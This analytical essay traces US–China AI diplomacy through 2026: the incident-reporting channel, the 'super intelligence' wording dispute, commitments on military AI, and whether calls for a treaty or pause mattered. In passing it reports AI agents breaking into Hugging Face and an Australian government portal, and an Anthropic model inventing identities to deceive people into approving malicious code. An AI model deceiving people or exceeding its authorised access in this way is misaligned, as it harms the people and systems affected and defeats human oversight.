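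About 34 months passed between the Woodside summit and the agreement on an incident channel. Almost 16 of those months fell between Trump's inauguration and his visit to Beijing in May 2026, so his administration's lack of interest could account for nearly half the wait. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times just before the visit that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

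The Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and MIRI published its draft treaty in November. Both appeared during this gap in the talks, so they can't have caused it, though they could in principle have prolonged it. Neither Sullivan nor Mehta mentions them.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Some Chinese experts wanted official talks back before Washington did. AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their return at Davos in January 2026, and that former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

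Washington changed its position after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm about the model had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. A senior American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

After the visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Yet the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but not AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that neither side explicitly mentioned technology in its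 readout of the meeting.

The two sides were also vague about the dialogue's purpose. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement included no agenda.

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July, but they took place in New York on the weekend of 19 September, about ten weeks after that. Xiao, writing before the talks, mentions several disputes from the intervening months. Bessent had suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched the leading American ones. A Chinese government database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao also criticises Beijing for never publishing clear aims for the dialogue, which left Washington to shape much of the agenda.

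### The Washington agreement

The New York talks were part of wider trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent focused on the incident reporting channel, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

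Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, which is worded almost identically, so officials from the two governments probably negotiated the text together.

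The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could overlap with the AI channel if, for example, an autonomous military system malfunctioned near the other side's forces, but neither government has said which line it would use.

### One dialogue with two names

The obvious difference between the two texts is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or "SI", wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake.

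The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term for "the applicable emerging technologies", according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue*. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry was more careful, saying that China "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reports that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term. China could respect and value the wording without adopting it, and its official account of the November summit still referred to artificial intelligence.

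A shared name would be of little use without a definition. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence, there has never been an "SI incident", and the attack by agents on Hugging Face in July would not count. But if SI means any AI at all, a chatbot that gives someone bad medical advice could cause one. The two governments need a definition between these.

Experts working unofficially have done some of the preparatory work. A group from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University compiled a glossary of AI terms. Neither government has to accept its definitions, but officials could use them as a first draft.

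### What is missing from the incident channel

The published texts don't specify which incidents the two governments must report, who will answer the line, or when it will open. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 points out that the White House also didn't say which agencies would run it.

Before the summit, Bessent gave some idea of what the channel is for. According to Arab48, he said the two sides had discussed unruly AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident could also be a stolen model or a market crash. These would require very different calls, because a government reporting an unruly agent is admitting a mistake, while one reporting a stolen model may be accusing the country it is calling.

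Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks the two leaders should quickly hear of anything affecting nuclear command systems. The analyst Paul Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. He thinks its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

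Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network. The published terms don't make clear whether this counts as an incident, whether the company must tell Washington, or which American office should call which Chinese one. An official who got through would also have to decide on the spot how much to reveal about the model.

The 1963 hotline also lacked agreed triggers when it opened, 71 days after the US and the Soviet Union signed the agreement. Seventy-one days after Xi's visit is 5 December 2026, so the lack of a working AI channel in November does not yet suggest an unusual delay.

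### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command".

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules could deprive China of a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would have supplied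 almost a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Xiao had advised against imposing new technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November anyway. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The official Chinese account contains nothing about the incident channel, the dialogue, guardrails or military AI.

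The reported results on military AI and guardrails come from American officials speaking to journalists. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also said AI should not authorise major military operations by itself, which is a narrower commitment than keeping humans involved in every military decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval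 is enough, an army could meet the requirement while AI chose hundreds of targets.

On paper, the commitment Bessent described goes well beyond the nuclear-AI statement because it also covers conventional weapons, and someone who believes in the ratchet could see it as the next step. But the Chinese government has not publicly confirmed it, though it has openly accepted the nuclear commitment. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested that the two countries deepen the nuclear consensus with detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. Bessent's version is broader than Sun's proposal and much less detailed.

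In Shenzhen, Trump said it was good to have safety measures, "at least on a minimum basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington the next day, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not specify their content, date or method.

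Relations stayed calm afterwards. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, though it could have let the suspension lapse in retaliation for the chip rules. Trump and Xi planned to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

| Measure | First raised | Agreed | State at the end of November 2026 | Causes of delay named by officials and experts |
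|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-AI statement | By late 2023 | November 2024, Lima | In place, with no way to check it; reported extension to other military decisions is unwritten | China's relations with Russia |
| Incident channel | November 2023, Woodside | September 2026, Washington | No published triggers, contacts or opening date | Export controls; Chinese doubts about extreme risks; Trump team's early lack of interest; mutual distrust; missing rules on company reporting |
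| Terminology agreement | Shared name announced in September 2026 | Washington claims agreement on "super intelligence"; Beijing only "respects" the wording | No shared definitions | None named |

### Did treaty demands get in the way?

None of the causes in the table is a demand for a treaty or a pause. If such demands crowded out smaller agreements, we would expect negotiators to complain about them, or about meetings in which a treaty took up the time. Xiao's list of obstacles is especially useful because she wrote it in September 2026, after Anthropic's call for a conditional pause and a summer of similar appeals. She blames sanctions, technology restrictions and talk of rivalry.

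The two governments also had no treaty on their agenda, so treaty negotiations could not have taken time from work on the hotline. Trade was a much more obvious competitor for that time, though it may also have helped. The New York talks on AI took place because the trade teams were already meeting there.

This evidence comes mostly from Americans, and some of those who described the Geneva talks were anonymous. Chinese negotiators have published almost nothing about what held them up. Officials might also miss some of the damage. If a civil servant never proposed a hotline because AI safety sounded extreme, that would not appear in any account of the negotiations.

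The best evidence that demands for a treaty or pause crowd out smaller agreements is Trump's reaction to the September calls for a slowdown. He dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Critics of treaty campaigns warn of this reaction, in which a president associates AI safety with surrendering to Beijing. The day after Xi's visit, Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

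But Trump had just approved the incident channel. If the calls for a slowdown did harm, they probably hurt the prospects for stronger safeguards, which he was reluctant to add in September. Even that harm may have been brief, since he promised joint guardrails eight weeks later.

### Did the small steps look moderate?

If demands for a treaty make small steps look moderate by comparison, we would expect officials to present those steps as the sensible alternative to a halt. Bessent came close when he promoted the alert system soon after ruling out a pause. But in his November speech, he defended the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," without contrasting it with a pause.

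Trump's language better fits a pattern of refusing something large and accepting something small. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", then added that "we have to watch it" and be careful. His support for minimal safety measures follows the same pattern.

A politician could easily talk this way even if nobody were campaigning for a treaty. Trump faces pressure from technology companies that want no rules and from voters who worry about AI, and minimal guardrails are a convenient compromise. Stronger evidence for anchoring would be an internal memo in which an adviser recommended the hotline because it would look mild beside a pause.

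### The incidents as a rival explanation

A third possibility is that AI itself frightened the two governments into acting. If so, we should find that officials cited particular models or accidents, acted soon after them, and chose measures that fit the danger.

The revival of talks in May 2026 meets all three conditions. Officials named Mythos as the reason, the summit came within weeks of the model's announcement, and they discussed an emergency channel because they feared what such a model could do to computer systems. Sullivan, who had described the Trump team as uninterested, said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

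The evidence that the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, contributed to the agreement is less direct. Bessent listed unruly agents among the subjects for the channel, and Xiao cited the attack as a reason to talk. She also pointed out that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped contain the OpenAI agents, so the response was already international. But more than two months passed between the attack and the agreement, and the two governments had already been discussing a channel.

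An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal in June, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Before Trump promised joint guardrails, he had already replaced the White House's cyber director because technology outages in the United States had grown so serious.

The incidents explain the timing of the 2026 agreements much better than they explain where the idea of a channel came from. Chinese leaders supported a channel in 2023, and even before Mythos, Chinese experts wanted the talks to resume. Officials may also find it easier to tell a journalist about a dangerous model than to admit that campaigners influenced them.

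Summits probably helped too. Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear-AI statement when they met in person, as Trump and Xi did on the dialogue and the channel. The delegates in Geneva had no summit coming up within weeks and agreed on nothing. Leaders want results to announce, and a hotline requires few concessions. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds that Trump is confident of the American lead, which gives him more freedom to approve talks.

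### What the dates can show

| Period | US–China steps | AI models and incidents | Calls to slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Woodside summit (November) | GPT-4 (March) | First pause letter (March) |
| 2024 | Geneva talks (May); nuclear-AI statement (November) | – | PauseAI's treaty proposal |
| October–November 2025 | No official AI talks | – | Statement on superintelligence; MIRI's draft treaty |
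| April–May 2026 | Dialogue announced (May) | Claude Mythos (April) | Sanders's panel (April) |
| June–August 2026 | No official AI talks | Breaches of an Australian portal (June) and Hugging Face (July) | Anthropic's conditional pause (June); "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Plan A (July) |
| September 2026 | New York talks; incident channel agreed | – | Amodei's essay (12 September) |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Outages in the United States | A member of Congress calls for a pause and a ban |

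The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared about two months after the Beijing summit, so it can't have caused the decision to start a dialogue. Dario Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, a week before the New York talks and 13 days before the White House announced the channel. Officials had been discussing the channel since at least May, so the essay can't have given them the idea.

A heated argument about slowing AI down also did not prevent the two governments from agreeing on a hotline. Chinese newspapers attacked Amodei's plan as containment, and Trump attacked the fears behind such plans as a conspiracy to help China. Just before the hotline was announced, Xi told Trump that they could continue the AI dialogue and guard together against malicious use.

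But the dates can't show whether the argument made the agreement weaker or stronger. Without the argument, the two sides might have settled on triggers and contacts in September, or Bessent might have struggled to interest Trump in a hotline at all. Drafts of the agreement from before and after 12 September would help to settle this. If officials removed details after the argument began, that would support crowding out. The campaigners would have a stronger case if officials added details, or if the White House only then made the channel a priority.

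It is also hard to compare periods with and without such demands, because somebody was calling for a pause throughout. The loudest calls came in two waves. Nothing happened between the governments for about six months after the superintelligence statement and MIRI's draft in late 2025, but they agreed on a channel within weeks of the calls of summer 2026. Mythos and the July attack, which came between the two waves, are the most likely reason for the difference. They may also have made the second wave louder. An AI accident can alarm campaigners and ministers at the same time, so it could lead to both the calls and the agreement even if neither affected the other.

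The latest call for a pause came too late to affect Shenzhen. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay about the risk of losing control of AI. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari then urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but she did not propose a treaty with China.

### The limit of the relationship

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to accept limits. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

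If McGuire is right, campaigners have little effect, and neither a softer nor a louder demand for a treaty would have won a more detailed agreement in September. The race had already limited what the two countries would agree to. Some of his colleagues in Washington have similarly low expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

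McGuire's judgement is hard to test because it concerns a limit that nobody can observe directly. He also made it before Shenzhen, where the two presidents appeared to go further on military AI and guardrails. But they did not define either commitment, and the Chinese side did not confirm them, so they may not have required either government to give anything up. A written text that defines "guardrails", agreed in Miami or later, would suggest that he set the limit too low.
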